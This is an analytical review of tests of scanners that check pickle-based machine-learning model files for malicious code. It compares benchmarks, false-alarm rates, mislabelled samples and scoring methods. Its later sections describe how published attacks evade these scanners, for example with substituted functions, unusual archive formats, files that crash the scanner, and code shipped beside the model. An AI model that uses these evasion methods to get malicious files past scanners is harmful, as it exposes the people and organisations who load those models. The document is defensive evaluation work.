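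AMTSO describes how antivirus testers can inflate their sample counts. A tester with 1,000 samples can run them through ten packers (programs that compress other programs) and claim to have tested 10,000. AMTSO notes the objection that the tester still has only 1,000 samples, because the packed copies behave the same way as the originals.

Disguised copies of a malicious file can show whether the disguise changes a scanner's verdict. Lan and colleagues gave files from five malicious pickle families misleading extensions, such as .txt and .py, or no extension. The verdict stayed the same in all 15 comparisons (five families for each of three scanners). They changed only the file names, so the result doesn't show whether repacking a file in an unusual archive would change the verdict.

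Even the count of families may exaggerate how much evidence there is. ModelAudit and Fickling each flagged all 50 harmless controls and every malicious family it gave a verdict on. Such uniform results are suspicious because they are what one would expect if the scripts had produced many files that test the same few features. If attacks that trigger or defeat a scanner for the same reason were counted as one family, that family could well include dozens of the benchmark's families, and 70 catches out of 70 might amount to a handful of independent successes.

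### Combining the scanners

Lan and colleagues tested two ways a second scanner could help. One is recovery, where the second tool gives a correct verdict on a family that the first left unfinished. Both ModelAudit and Fickling did this for all 48 malicious families that ModelScan had left unfinished. This alone is weak evidence that they can tell malicious files from harmless ones, because a scanner that flags nearly everything would also catch nearly all the malicious files. ModelAudit also flagged all 20 harmless families that ModelScan had left unfinished.

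The other way to combine scanners is a union, in which the organisation rejects a file if any scanner flags it. A union therefore keeps every false alarm that any of its scanners raises. ModelAudit had already caught every malicious sample, so adding the other two scanners produced no further catches. Fickling added no catches or false alarms beyond those of the other two tools.

| Arrangement | Malicious families caught (of 70) | Harmless families flagged (of 65) |
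|---|---|---|
| ModelScan alone | 22 | 0 |
| ModelAudit alone | 70 | 60 |
| Any of the three scanners flags the file | 70 | 60 |
| ModelScan or Fickling flags the file | 70 | 50 |
| ModelScan first, then ModelAudit where ModelScan did not finish | 70 | 20 |

Lan and colleagues did not report results for the last two arrangements, but both can be worked out from their counts. ModelScan caught all ten malicious families on which Fickling gave no verdict. How much a scanner adds therefore depends on which others the organisation already runs, and Fickling is very useful beside ModelScan but redundant beside ModelAudit.

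The setup in the last row caught every attack with a third of the false alarms. The whole reduction in false alarms comes from accepting ModelScan's 45 "clean" verdicts, which were all correct here. But if an attacker uses a function missing from ModelScan's denylist, ModelAudit never scans the file. Running ModelScan first is also slow, with a median time of 14.3 seconds per file, against 0.96 for ModelAudit and 0.065 for Fickling, on a machine whose specifications Lan and colleagues did not record.

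The benchmark can't show whether several scanners together catch more attacks than the best single one, because ModelAudit's perfect score left no room for improvement. Work on ordinary source code suggests that they can. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) cites a test on 192 real vulnerabilities in 27 C programs, where single analysis tools missed between 47% and 80%. Combinations of tools missed between 30% and 69%, but flagged 15 percentage points more of the functions.

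### How far the numbers carry

When testers build the sample files themselves, they know what each file does, so nobody has to argue over whether a particular use of getattr is innocent. The test is also easy to repeat. Lan and colleagues published the scripts, fingerprints of every file, the scanner versions, the raw output of all 510 runs and their ruling on each, so someone with a newer version of ModelScan can check whether it finishes scanning the 78 families that version 0.8.6 did not.

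The results are much weaker as a forecast, because every file is artificial and nobody changed a file after seeing a scanner catch it, which is the first thing a serious attacker would do. Even if the 70 malicious families were a random sample of independent attacks, catching all of them would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4%. They are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

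Precision is the benchmark measure that applies least well to real use, because just over half of the labelled families are malicious. If a company scanned 10,000 files, 10 of them malicious, and the false-positive and false-negative rates stayed the same as in the benchmark, ModelAudit would raise 10 correct warnings and about 9,220 false ones. Its precision would drop from 54% to 0.1%. Lan and colleagues warn against reading their precision figures as predictions.

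It is not obvious whether an artificial test will make a tool look more or less accurate than it is on real files. Delaitre and colleagues compared bug finders on generated Java programs and on two real ones, and precision was mostly higher on the generated code, which is simpler. With model files, an artificial test may well exaggerate false alarms instead, since Lan and colleagues filled their harmless set with awkward custom objects that most real models don't contain.

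### A study of scanning as a gate

In *Detecting AI Pickling*, a paper for the security training organisation SANS, Nice (2026) asked whether static scanning is dependable enough to decide which outside models may enter a company's internal store of approved models. Nice built harmless and poisoned files using three common ways of saving a pickle-based model, and injected malicious code into the poisoned ones through several groups of high-risk pickle instructions. Nice then examined the files with Fickling, ModelScan, PickleScan and pickletools, a standard Python module that lists a pickle's instructions without running them.

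Scanning before loading detected injected code in this collection, but some tools flagged too many harmless models and others missed poisoned files in particular formats. Nice concluded that a pass-or-fail rule based on a single tool is brittle.

Both studies found that scanners flag too many files, but they differ on misses. Lan and colleagues never saw a scanner call a malicious file clean, while Nice found that poisoned files got past scanners. Part of the difference may come from how the studies classify results. The eBay scheme labels a scan that stops without a warning "incomplete", but a company screening files can mistake it for a pass.

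### Toolmakers' own tests

Much of the published evidence comes from the companies that make the scanners. AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2018) recommends samples that are real, common, fresh and varied, and that testers have collected independently of the security vendors. A company testing its own product cannot meet the last condition. In the wider field, *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 tools that look for security flaws in source code, found that nearly all of the tools' evaluations used custom benchmarks.

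Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, from September 2025, reports that Fickling caught 100% of malicious files and passed 99% of clean ones. The company built an allowlist for machine-learning files by inspecting the imports in 3,000 pickles from the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories and keeping the harmless imports. It tested the list on clean pickles from public repositories and on malicious ones it made by injecting attack code into files from that clean set.

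The 100% detection rate was nearly guaranteed, because an injected attack could get past the scanner only by using something Trail of Bits had approved as safe. The test shows that the code works as designed, but it was unlikely to reveal a mistake in the company's judgement of what is safe.

The 99% is more informative, because real harmless models can surprise a toolmaker, though Trail of Bits does not say whether the clean test files were separate from the 3,000 used to build the list. It also differs sharply from Fickling's result at eBay, where the tool raised false alarms on all 50 harmless controls. The two tests probably used different lists, since Fickling's default list is much shorter than its machine-learning one. They also used different harmless files, and eBay's were hard cases. An organisation choosing Fickling would need to know which list is active before using either number.

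Promptfoo, the company behind ModelAudit, has published two tests. Webster's *ModelAudit vs ModelScan* compared the two tools in June 2025 on 11 files generated by the company's own script. ModelAudit reported 16 issues and ModelScan 3, but ModelAudit could report two issues for a single malicious pickle, one for the dangerous function and one for the instruction that called it, while ModelScan reported only the function. Counted by file, ModelAudit flagged 8 and ModelScan 3. Four of the 11 were configuration files or another format that ModelScan does not read. The comparison shows that ModelAudit covers more kinds of file, but it gives almost no evidence about false alarms because only one of the five pickles was a harmless model.

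The other test measured false alarms. According to Chhabria's *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* (2026), Promptfoo ran the scanner on real Hugging Face models, adjusted the rules to remove false alarms, and repeated the process over several rounds. The work covered more than 1,000 models in 14 formats and ended with no false alarms on a final run of 100. Because the rules had been adjusted until the false alarms went away, this result applies to models much like those already scanned. About 200 more models later produced no false alarms either, which would be better evidence if nobody changed the rules after looking at them, but Chhabria does not make that clear. At eBay, ModelAudit raised 60 false alarms on 65 harmless families from a collection that Promptfoo had no part in choosing.

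Toolmakers are better placed to look for crashes, where a biased choice of samples does little harm. The network-equipment company Cisco built pickle-fuzzer, which generates unusual pickles, and two of these crashed Cisco's own model scanner. Cisco added checks to keep the scanner running when it meets unexpected input, and it now detects both files. Cisco suggests that pickle-fuzzer could also help other scanners, including ModelScan, Fickling and PickleScan.

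## Tests on model files taken from public hubs

Files from a hub avoid the main weakness of generated ones, because most of their creators only wanted to share a model and gave no thought to scanners. But researchers have to judge for themselves which files are malicious, and they sometimes get it wrong. Most of the published evidence comes from three overlapping labelled collections.

| Collection | Harmless files | Malicious files | Basis for the labels |
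|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall's | 252 | 84 | Popularity and spot checks for harmless files, earlier scanners' findings for most malicious ones |
| SafePickle's | 648 | 79 | Reading each pickle as Python code |
| PickleBench (Qin) | 959 | 92 | PickleBall's labels after a check, plus manual inspection of new files |

### Where the files and labels came from

To build the PickleBall collection, Kellas and colleagues examined the 400 most downloaded pickle models whose documentation told users to load them with a particular library, and chose 16 libraries that define their own model classes. They then gathered 252 models made with those libraries, each with at least 100 downloads a month. They assumed that popular models are harmless, and partly checked this by looking at scanner warnings and at any unexpected import that a restricted loader rejected.

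Sentence-transformers, a library for comparing the meaning of texts, supplied 76 of the 252 files and YOLO supplied 63, while three libraries supplied one each. A tool's score therefore depends heavily on how it handles those two libraries. For example, PyTorch's weights-only mode loaded 62% of the files, but its average success rate was 75% when each of the 16 libraries counted equally.

Two earlier scanning projects had reported 82 of the 84 malicious files on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to get past scanners. The files from the hub include only those that some scanner had already caught, so detection rates on this collection are probably higher than they would be for all malicious files on the hub.

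Ohayon and colleagues also took their 727 files from Hugging Face, covering image recognition, language and decision support, but they do not explain how they chose them. They translated each pickle into Python and looked for operations that loading a model doesn't require. Their translator uses PickleScan's code to find pickles inside a file and Fickling's to read them, so files that defeat those two tools may have been hard to label. Known malicious models are scarce, so some of their 79 malicious models are probably also among PickleBall's 84.

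This report adds the first author's name to PickleBench (Qin) because an unrelated benchmark from 2026 is also called PickleBench. Qin and colleagues combined all 336 PickleBall files with 715 others: the 685 hub files without a scan result, the 21 that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and nine attacks that the researchers built. Seven of the nine attacks wrap a pickle in an archive or compressed format that scanners tend not to open, and the other two tamper with Python's lookup table for imports.

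PickleBall's files make up 83 of the 92 malicious files in PickleBench (Qin), so a scanner's detection rates on the two collections are mostly based on the same files. PickleBench's new harmless files are not a fair sample of what people download, because they include none of the thousands that Hugging Face's scan had marked "safe" or "caution".

### Scores on PickleBench (Qin)

Qin and colleagues ran the latest versions of three existing scanners alongside their own scanner, DITTO. The DITTO figures are averages over three runs, because its language model does not always produce the same output.

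| | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling | DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning coverage | 79.3% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 4.9% | 28.7% | 99.5% | 0.7% |
| False-negative rate | 8.4% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| F1 | 0.776 | 0.382 | 0.147 | 0.966 |
| Average seconds per file | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 4.2 |

The error rates cover only the files that a scanner finished, which makes ModelScan look better than it is. Its false-negative rate of 8.4% is 7 misses among 83 malicious files, but it left another nine unfinished, so it caught 76 of 92, or 83%. An organisation could block every unfinished file, but ModelScan also failed to finish 209 harmless ones. Including its 37 false alarms, the organisation would block 246 of the 959 harmless files. With PickleScan, it would block about 283, because that tool flagged about 272 and left 11 unfinished. Under this policy, the gap between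 the two tools is much smaller than the gap between their false-positive rates of 4.9% and 28.7%.

PickleScan's false-negative rate of 0% similarly leaves out the seven wrapped attacks. None of the three existing scanners could read them, and an unread file does not count as a miss.

Fickling missed only one malicious file, but it flagged nearly everything, as it did with the generated files at eBay.

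DITTO has by far the best result, but its makers assembled the benchmark. The nine attacks they added illustrate two problems that DITTO was designed to solve, so its success on them is unsurprising. Its low false-positive rate is more impressive, because the harmless files came from many publishers and ranged from 42 bytes to 31.7 gigabytes. That rate depends on the language model, though, and no other team has yet published a test of DITTO on files the team chose itself.

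### Scores on PickleBall's files

Ali and Case ran seven tools, including their own ModelShield, on the 336 PickleBall files. Kellas and colleagues had already tested two other tools on the same files, PyTorch's weights-only mode and the early system-call monitor ModelTracer.

| Tool | Malicious files flagged (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 |
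| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |
| Weights-only mode | 84 | 95 |
| DynaHug | 84 | 252 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 0 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 |

For the restricted loaders, PickleBall and the weights-only mode, "flagged" means that the model failed to load or work properly.

ModelAudit flagged 36% of these harmless files, against 92% of the harmless families in eBay's test. The two tests used slightly different versions, but the difference in files probably matters more, since most of eBay's harmless files were awkward custom objects. ModelScan also did far better here than in eBay's test, where it didn't finish scanning 48 of 70 malicious families. Testing on generated files seems to have made both tools look worse than testing on hub files does.

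In Ali and Case's test, DynaHug flagged every file because the classifier they used had been trained only on text-generation models. Nambiar and colleagues had reported an F1 of up to 0.996 for DynaHug in tests on more than 25,000 models, so a scanner's score can depend heavily on how well the test suits it.

General antivirus programs are a poor substitute for any of these tools. Ohayon and colleagues found that ClamAV, a free antivirus program, caught 27% of the malicious files in PickleBall's set and 4% of those in their own. VirusTotal, a service that combines results from dozens of antivirus engines, caught 8% of each set. But they only looked up each file's fingerprint on VirusTotal, so a file that nobody had submitted before would produce no warning. Nambiar and colleagues uploaded five malicious models to the service, and none of its 64 engines detected any of them.

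### Why the same scanner gets different scores

Four teams have run ModelScan on PickleBall's files, and three have run PickleScan and Fickling. Qin and colleagues did not publish separate results for these files, but subtracting the results for their own files from the benchmark totals gives close estimates. Ohayon and colleagues published percentages, so most of their counts below are worked out from those. They also counted the collection differently, as 255 harmless and 82 malicious files.

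| Scanner | Study | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelScan | Ali and Case | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 76 of 83 | 16 of 253 |
| ModelScan | Ohayon and colleagues | 82 of 82 | 255 of 255 |
| PickleScan | Ali and Case | 79 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | All that it finished | About 95 of 253 |
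| PickleScan | Ohayon and colleagues | 69 of 71 | 19 of 255 |
| Fickling | Ali and Case | 2 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 82 of 83 | About 251 of 253 |
| Fickling | Ohayon and colleagues | 88% | 43% |

Three teams report almost identical results for ModelScan, as expected from a tool that compares imports with a fixed list. Ohayon and colleagues instead found that it flagged every file. They treated any issue count above zero as a detection, which sounds much like what the others did, and they do not explain the result. The most likely reason seems to be a fault in how they ran the tool or read its output, so their ModelScan figures should carry little weight.

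#### Unknown imports

PickleScan's false alarms range from 16 to about 95 on practically the same files, because the teams differed on whether to count its middle rating, for unknown imports, as a detection. Ohayon and colleagues counted a file as malicious only if PickleScan included it in its "Infected files" total. Qin and colleagues counted unknown imports as detections, which is why they credit PickleScan with catching their two lookup-table attacks. Ali and Case do not state their rule, but all 16 of their false alarms came from getattr, so they must not have counted unknown imports.

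PickleScan missed five of PickleBall's malicious files in the test by Ali and Case, though one of them turned out to be harmless. It missed none of those it finished scanning in the test by Qin and colleagues. An organisation that follows the stricter reading and rejects files with unknown imports would therefore catch about four more malicious files, but it would also reject about 80 more harmless ones. The weights-only mode blocked a similar number of harmless models, 95, which makes sense because both approaches reject any name that isn't on a list of known-safe names.

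#### Crashes and containers

Fickling's scores are the strangest. Ali and Case report that it caught 2 of the 84 malicious files and wrongly flagged all 252 harmless ones. They explain that Fickling could not open PyTorch's archives and crashed on some instructions. That accounts for the misses but not the false alarms, since a tool that cannot open a file should not flag it. Ali and Case may have counted a failed scan as a miss when the file was malicious and as a false alarm when it was harmless.

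Qin and colleagues got a verdict from Fickling on all 336 PickleBall files, so they presumably gave it the pickle from inside each archive or used a function that unpacks the archive. This method raised Fickling's detection rate from 2% to 99%, but the tool was no more useful with its default allowlist because it flagged nearly every file, malicious or not.

Failed scans probably also affected the results in the SafePickle paper. Ohayon and colleagues recorded each verdict as malicious, benign or failed, and their percentages for PickleScan are possible only if 11 of the 82 malicious files were left out. The effect on the Fickling results seems much larger. They report that Fickling caught 57.14% of the malicious files in their own collection and passed 85.71% of the harmless ones, with an F1 of 62.75%. If they used the standard formula, those three figures can only be based on 77 or 154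 of the 727 files.

#### Versions and choice of files

The scanner version seems to explain little of the difference between the two teams' results. Ohayon and colleagues used PickleScan 0.0.30 and Ali and Case used 1.0.4, but both versions passed 236 harmless files. The older version raised three more alarms, and Ohayon and colleagues also counted three more harmless files. PickleScan may have flagged exactly those three, perhaps because they were malicious files miscounted as harmless. The version should matter more for attacks that researchers published after 0.0.30 came out, but PickleBall's files do not include any of these.

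A scanner's false-positive rate depends heavily on which harmless files are used to test it. PickleScan 0.0.30 flagged 7% of PickleBall's harmless files but all 648 of SafePickle's. Ordinary variety among models could hardly explain so large a difference. If Ohayon and colleagues drew their harmless files from those that Hugging Face's scanners had already flagged, PickleScan would inevitably flag them again. They note that about 98% of the hub's warnings are false, so such files would have been easy to find.

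#### Two kinds of F1

The SafePickle paper also compares scores that do not measure the same thing. Ohayon and colleagues give their random forest an F1 of 0.90 on their own collection, against 0.63 for Fickling, the best of the existing scanners. The random forest's detection rates fit a held-out fifth of the data, in which it caught 14 of 16 malicious files and raised 4 false alarms on 130 harmless ones. The standard formula gives

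F1 = 2 × 14 / (2 × 14 + 4 + 2) = 0.82

The published 0.90 is the average of this number and the equivalent score for recognising harmless files, which is 0.98. The PickleScan figure in the same comparison uses the standard formula without averaging. When both are scored with the standard formula, the random forest still scores higher, but by a smaller margin, and its detection rate is based on only 16 malicious files.

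The correction changes the ranking on PickleBall's 82 malicious and 255 harmless files. The random forest caught 93% of the malicious files and passed 61% of the harmless ones. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 of 0.81 for it and 0.76 for PickleBall, but the standard formula gives the random forest about 0.59. That puts it below both PickleBall and PickleScan (0.87).

### A harmless file with a malicious label

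One of the 84 files labelled malicious in PickleBall is an ordinary language model that classifies the sentiment of tweets. Qin and colleagues found this by inspecting the file and running it in a sandbox. Ali and Case reached the same conclusion while working out why ModelShield had not flagged it. Kellas and colleagues made two of the 84 files themselves and took the rest from two earlier scanning projects, so the label must have come from one of those projects. Their paper won a Distinguished Artifact Award at a leading security conference (Purdue University, 2025), so even well-regarded research material can contain this kind of error.

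Correcting the label improves some tools' scores and worsens others'. ModelScan, PickleScan and ModelAudit all passed the file, so their misses drop from 9 to 8, 5 to 4 and 2 to 1, respectively. PickleBall blocked it because none of its lists cover the *transformers* library the model needs. This was counted as a stopped attack but should have been its 52nd false alarm. Ali and Case left the wrong label in their scores because removing it would not change the order of the tools, while Qin and colleagues counted the file as harmless.

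Kellas and colleagues say that another of ModelScan's nine misses contains extra stop instructions, so Python's normal loader would finish before it reached the harmful part. Two more are probably the files they made to get past scanners. That leaves about five hub files with a working attack that ModelScan failed to recognise. Five misses is still a bad result for an organisation that relies on ModelScan alone, but too few to estimate a miss rate precisely.

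### Malicious files that do no harm

ModelShield's 37 misses put its F1 at 0.72, behind ModelScan and PickleScan, although it raised no false alarms. Ali and Case examined each miss.

| Reason for the miss | Files |
|---|---|
| The file was harmless and had the wrong label | 1 |
| The attack needed a package missing from the test machine | 5 |
| The attack targeted Windows, and the test machine ran Linux | 4 |
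| The attack had a programming error or needed a file that was missing | 4 |
| The code ran but only printed something | 16 |
| The code ran but only wrote a file to a harmless location | 4 |
| The code ran and did nothing harmful in some other way | 3 |

The last three rows cover 23 files that ran without harmful behaviour. One opened a debugger, another prepared code but never ran it, and a third only rebuilt an array from data in memory, so it may be another mislabelled file. Most of the rest look like demonstrations that a pickle can run code.

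ModelTracer's 40 misses probably have a similar cause. Some were attacks that only read or write files, which it ignores, but a file that only prints a message also leaves very little for any system-call monitor to detect.

Harmless demonstration files are most worth keeping in tests of static scanners, because a static scanner that catches one would very likely catch the same file with a damaging command. An attacker might also upload a harmless version to see whether the hub's scanners notice it.

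ModelShield is a dynamic scanner meant to report harmful actions. The demonstration files take none, so counting them as misses penalises it for working as designed. These files may also make static scanners look better than they are, because people demonstrating a known weakness tend to use the best-known functions, which every denylist contains.

Ali and Case argue that none of the 37 misses is a classification error, since ModelShield never detected a harmful pattern and then failed to flag it. That is too generous to the tool as a whole, because users care whether a file is dangerous, and at least nine of the missed files were. The five attacks with missing packages would have worked on a victim's machine that had those packages, and ModelShield caught all five after the researchers installed them. The four Windows attacks would have worked on Windows.

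A fairer score would leave out the mislabelled file, the 23 that did nothing harmful and the four broken ones. Excluding two of the broken files is debatable, because they refer to scripts that may have been in the original repository. Of the remaining 56 files, ModelShield caught 47 (84%) in the original test and 52 (93%) with the packages installed. This adjustment relies on the ModelShield team's own analysis of its misses, but the published table gives a reason for each, so others can check it.

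Ideally, each file would have two labels, one for whether it can run code that loading the model doesn't need and another for whether that code does harm. Testers could then credit a static scanner for catching a demonstration without treating its score as a measure of how well it detects working attacks. None of the three collections has both labels. An organisation that borrows PickleBall's files for its own tests can add the second label with fairly little work, since only 84 files need it and Ali and Case have already sorted 37 of them.

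## Tests against published evasion techniques

Scanners had already caught nearly all the malicious files in PickleBall's collection, so the collection is weak evidence of how scanners would perform against attackers who study them first. Several research teams have run a harsher test by working out how scanners fail, building files to exploit those failures, and counting how many got through.

The published techniques fall into five families, sorted here by why the scanner fails:

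- Substituted function: the file calls a function that is on no denylist but does the same job as one that is, usually by calling it internally.
- Unopened packaging: the loader can unpack the file but the scanner can't, so the scanner never reads the pickle.
- Scanner error: the scanner meets something it didn't expect and stops, while the more tolerant loader carries on.
- State-dependent target: an earlier instruction changes what a later one will import, so the dangerous function never appears as the named target of an import.
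- Outside code: the model file relies on code that reaches the user's machine separately, such as a Python package or a script beside the model.

The fix depends largely on why the scanner failed. Sometimes a vendor can add one entry to a list, but sometimes it has to change how the scanner works.

### Substituted functions

A denylist has to name every function that can do harm, including functions that only pass their input to a dangerous one. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) searched for such functions in Python's standard library and in NumPy, SymPy and Pandas, which many people who load models already have. Their program cut 1,805 candidates to 447 by discarding functions whose input could not reach anything dangerous. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then wrote test calls for the rest, and the program ran the calls to see which worked.

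This process produced 104 working functions, and the researchers found another 29 with some manual effort. Four of the 133 do the same job as getattr, which scanners do list. The others can do harm directly, for example by running a command or overwriting a file. Each denylist entry blocks one function, and finding another now takes little effort.

Liu and colleagues tested all 133 on PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's own pickle scan, and an online scanner from Protect AI that Hugging Face also uses. Protect AI's scanner did best but missed 89%. The other three missed nearly all.

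For Hugging Face's scan, that result depends on counting the middle label as a miss, as Liu and colleagues did. They argue that many of the functions have innocent names and that users stop reading warnings they see constantly. That fairly describes most individual users, but an organisation that rejects every file with an unrecognised import would stop far more of these attacks. It would also reject many harmless models, though the tests don't show how many because they included no harmless files.

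Two later studies tested newer scanner versions. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, used 57 files based on substituted functions from the earlier work. Ali and Case tested 15 functions in their evaluation of ModelShield. The table shows how many each scanner caught, with its version in brackets.

| Study | Functions or files tested | PickleScan | ModelScan | Fickling | ModelAudit |
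|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, August 2025 | 133 | Almost none (0.0.26) | Almost none (0.8.5) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pradhan and colleagues, July 2026 | 57 | 7 (0.0.32) | 0 (0.8.7) | 57 (0.1.5) | Not tested |
| Ali and Case, November 2026 | 15 | 11 (1.0.4) | 7 (0.8.8) | 15 (0.1.11) | 14 (0.2.45) |

The test sets differ too much to show a clear trend, although the rows suggest rapid improvement. Five of the 15 functions that Ali and Case used are notorious and should be on any denylist, and all four scanners caught them. Of the other ten, PickleScan caught six, ModelScan two, ModelAudit nine and Fickling all ten.

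Liu and colleagues had earlier tested nearly the same ten functions, when PickleScan caught one and ModelScan caught none. This is the fairest comparison available, and it shows that PickleScan has improved. However, Liu and colleagues had already published these functions, so the maintainers could simply have added them to the list. The result is no reason to expect PickleScan to catch a substitute that nobody has published.

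Fickling caught everything in both later tests because it flags any import outside its very short allowlist. ModelAudit missed only one file, on which it hung without giving a verdict. PyTorch's weights-only mode, which also uses an allowlist, blocked all 57 files that Pradhan and colleagues tried.

### Packaging that scanners don't open

For packaging, Liu and colleagues traced how five frameworks (NumPy, joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NeMo) get from a file on disk to the pickle inside it, and found 22 loading paths. They then tested each path with the same attack, a plain system command that any scanner should recognise. On 19 of the paths, all four scanners missed it. Protect AI's online scanner again did best, but it handled only the other three, and not all of those completely.

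This count is of paths, not files. All four scanners could read raw pickles and at least some ZIP archives, which probably account for most of the pickle files people download. The 22 paths also overlap. Twelve of them come from six compression methods, which a file can use either directly in joblib or inside a NeMo archive. A scanner that could decompress all six and look inside NeMo archives would cover more than half the list. But an attacker can choose the rarest path, so good coverage of ordinary files gives little assurance.

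Ali and Case tested ten cases. Nine concern packaging and one is a scanner error. ModelScan caught 2, PickleScan 3, Fickling 3 and ModelAudit 5. Five of the ten were compressed joblib files, and all four scanners missed all five, although Liu and colleagues had described the problem in August 2025.

Some of the other misses seem to come from the test setup. ModelScan and Fickling both missed an attack in PyTorch's ordinary ZIP archive, although ModelScan had handled that format in the earlier study and Qin and colleagues got Fickling to give verdicts on PyTorch files. PickleScan has no result for the NumPy case. The scores of 2 and 3 may therefore be slightly too low, but correcting them would not change the result for compressed files.

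The framework maintainers can sometimes remove a loading path, which helps every scanner at once. Liu and colleagues reported what they found, and the responses varied:

- The Keras team closed one path in version 3.9.0.
- NVIDIA closed one of the two routes in NeMo. It left the other open for review a year later, because it could not fix it "without rendering the application unusable."
- The team behind TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models on servers, regarded its nested archives as an intentional feature.
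- Protect AI updated its online scanner for nested archives and compressed joblib files.

PyTorch still reads its old TAR layout too, and an attacker has since used it in a model uploaded to Hugging Face.

Scanners therefore have to keep up with loaders that will go on accepting odd formats. DITTO and ModelShield avoid this by using the real loader. DITTO caught all seven packaging attacks that Qin and colleagues borrowed from the earlier work, while ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling could not read any of them. ModelShield caught all ten of Ali and Case's packaging and scanner-error cases.

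### Files that stop the scanner

A scanner that can open the archive may still fail on its contents. Liu and colleagues looked for places where a scanner, or a library it uses, raises an error. They built files to trigger those errors and kept the ones that the machine-learning framework still loaded. Nine worked, and seven of those got past all four scanners.

Six of the nine errors come from Python's standard ZIP library, which scanners use to open PyTorch files. PyTorch's own reader accepts archives that this library rejects. Two more errors occurred in both PickleScan and ModelScan, so running both tools would not have helped against them. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) looks for related disagreements by fuzzing: it generates unusual inputs to find ones that different implementations of Python's pickle handle differently.

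Ali and Case later included only one of the nine errors, which had affected both PickleScan and ModelScan. PickleScan 1.0.4, Fickling and ModelAudit caught it, but ModelScan 0.8.8 still missed it. It is unclear how current versions handle the other eight.

When a scanner does not open a file's packaging or stops with an error, the damage depends heavily on whether files without a verdict are blocked or let through. Liu and colleagues count a stopped scanner as a successful bypass, which is right if the file is then let through. On Qin and colleagues' benchmark, blocking every file that PickleScan could not finish scanning would have stopped all seven packaging attacks, but would also have blocked 11 harmless files. The same rule with ModelScan would have blocked 209 harmless files.

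Blocking files when a scan fails takes little effort, but it works only if the scanner reports the failure. If a tool skips contents it does not recognise and then exits normally, no reported failure triggers the block.

### Targets that depend on earlier changes

Qin and colleagues discovered the state-dependent attack that uses Python's lookup table for imports, and they built two files to test it. One changes the table directly and the other calls a function that changes it. The results show four different ways for a scan to turn out:

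- ModelScan finished scanning both files and passed them as clean.
- Fickling could not read either file because of a bug in its parser.
- PickleScan flagged both, but only because they import a module that is on neither of its lists. It did not work out which function the file would end up calling.
- DITTO caught both in all three runs, because it records changes to the table and connects them to the later import.

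PickleScan's warning would still have been enough to stop the attack if somebody had acted on it. But acting on every such warning would also have meant acting on the many false alarms that PickleScan raised on the rest of the benchmark.

Two files from the team that built DITTO are not much evidence, and the verdict also depends on which language model the scanner uses. DITTO classified the whole benchmark correctly with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but did worse with GPT-4.1-nano than with its default model. ModelShield should also be able to catch this family, since the dangerous function still has to run, but Ali and Case did not test it on these techniques.

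### Code outside the model file

Pradhan and colleagues, the team that built DynaHug, concentrated on attacks in which part of the harmful code arrives separately. They made three types of file:

- The first calls a function from a public Python package that can run commands. The user has to install the package.
- The second calls a function in a Python script that the attacker supplies with the model. The user has to download the script as well.
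- The third names a class that scanners and loaders trust. The user has previously installed a package that replaces this class with the attacker's version.

PickleBench (Pradhan) injects each type into the same 1,000 text-generation models from Hugging Face, producing 3,000 malicious files, and uses 3,000 other popular text-generation models for comparison. It tests three static scanners, PyTorch's weights-only mode and ModelTracer, the early system-call monitor.

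| Tool | Public package (of 1,000) | Script beside the model (of 1,000) | Replaced class (of 1,000) | Harmless files flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan 0.0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan 0.8.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling 0.1.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| Weights-only mode, PyTorch 2.9.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

The 3,000 malicious files provide less evidence than 3,000 independent tests would, because they come from three techniques and about 20 commands. Every file of the second type calls the same function, so a scanner that relies on import names will treat those 1,000 files almost identically, and ModelScan's 1,000 misses there amount to roughly one observation. The paper's headline figure, that the replaced class evades scanners 63% of the time, is also unhelpful because it averages over five tools, two of which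 caught nothing and one of which flagged nearly everything.

#### What the false alarms mean

The zeros for PickleScan and ModelScan in the last column are not very impressive either. The only harmless models Pradhan and colleagues tested were ones that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, so a model that PickleScan wrongly flags would rarely have been in the test.

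The weights-only mode blocked 54 harmless files, or 1.8%. It had blocked 37.7% of PickleBall's harmless models, which cover many more libraries. An organisation that uses only mainstream language models should expect a rate closer to 1.8%.

Fickling flagged 94% of the harmless files and crashed on 24 of the other 166, so it gave only 142 a clean result. Pradhan and colleagues then extended Fickling's allowlist with the names that PyTorch's weights-only mode allows, but this only reduced the false alarms to 2,374. Of these, 2,370 came from a separate check of how data moves through the file, which gives a lower severity rating. Ignoring that rating would leave four false alarms, but the paper does not report how many malicious files would still get the higher rating. That number is worth finding out, because ignoring the lower rating could make Fickling a usable scanner for these models.

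#### What the misses mean

PickleScan's score of zero again depends on how its middle rating, "suspicious", is counted. When Pradhan and colleagues uploaded examples to Hugging Face, the hub's version of PickleScan marked the first two types as suspicious because their imports were not on its allowlist, but it passed the third, the replaced class. The hub's JFrog, Protect AI, ClamAV and VirusTotal checks flagged none of the three.

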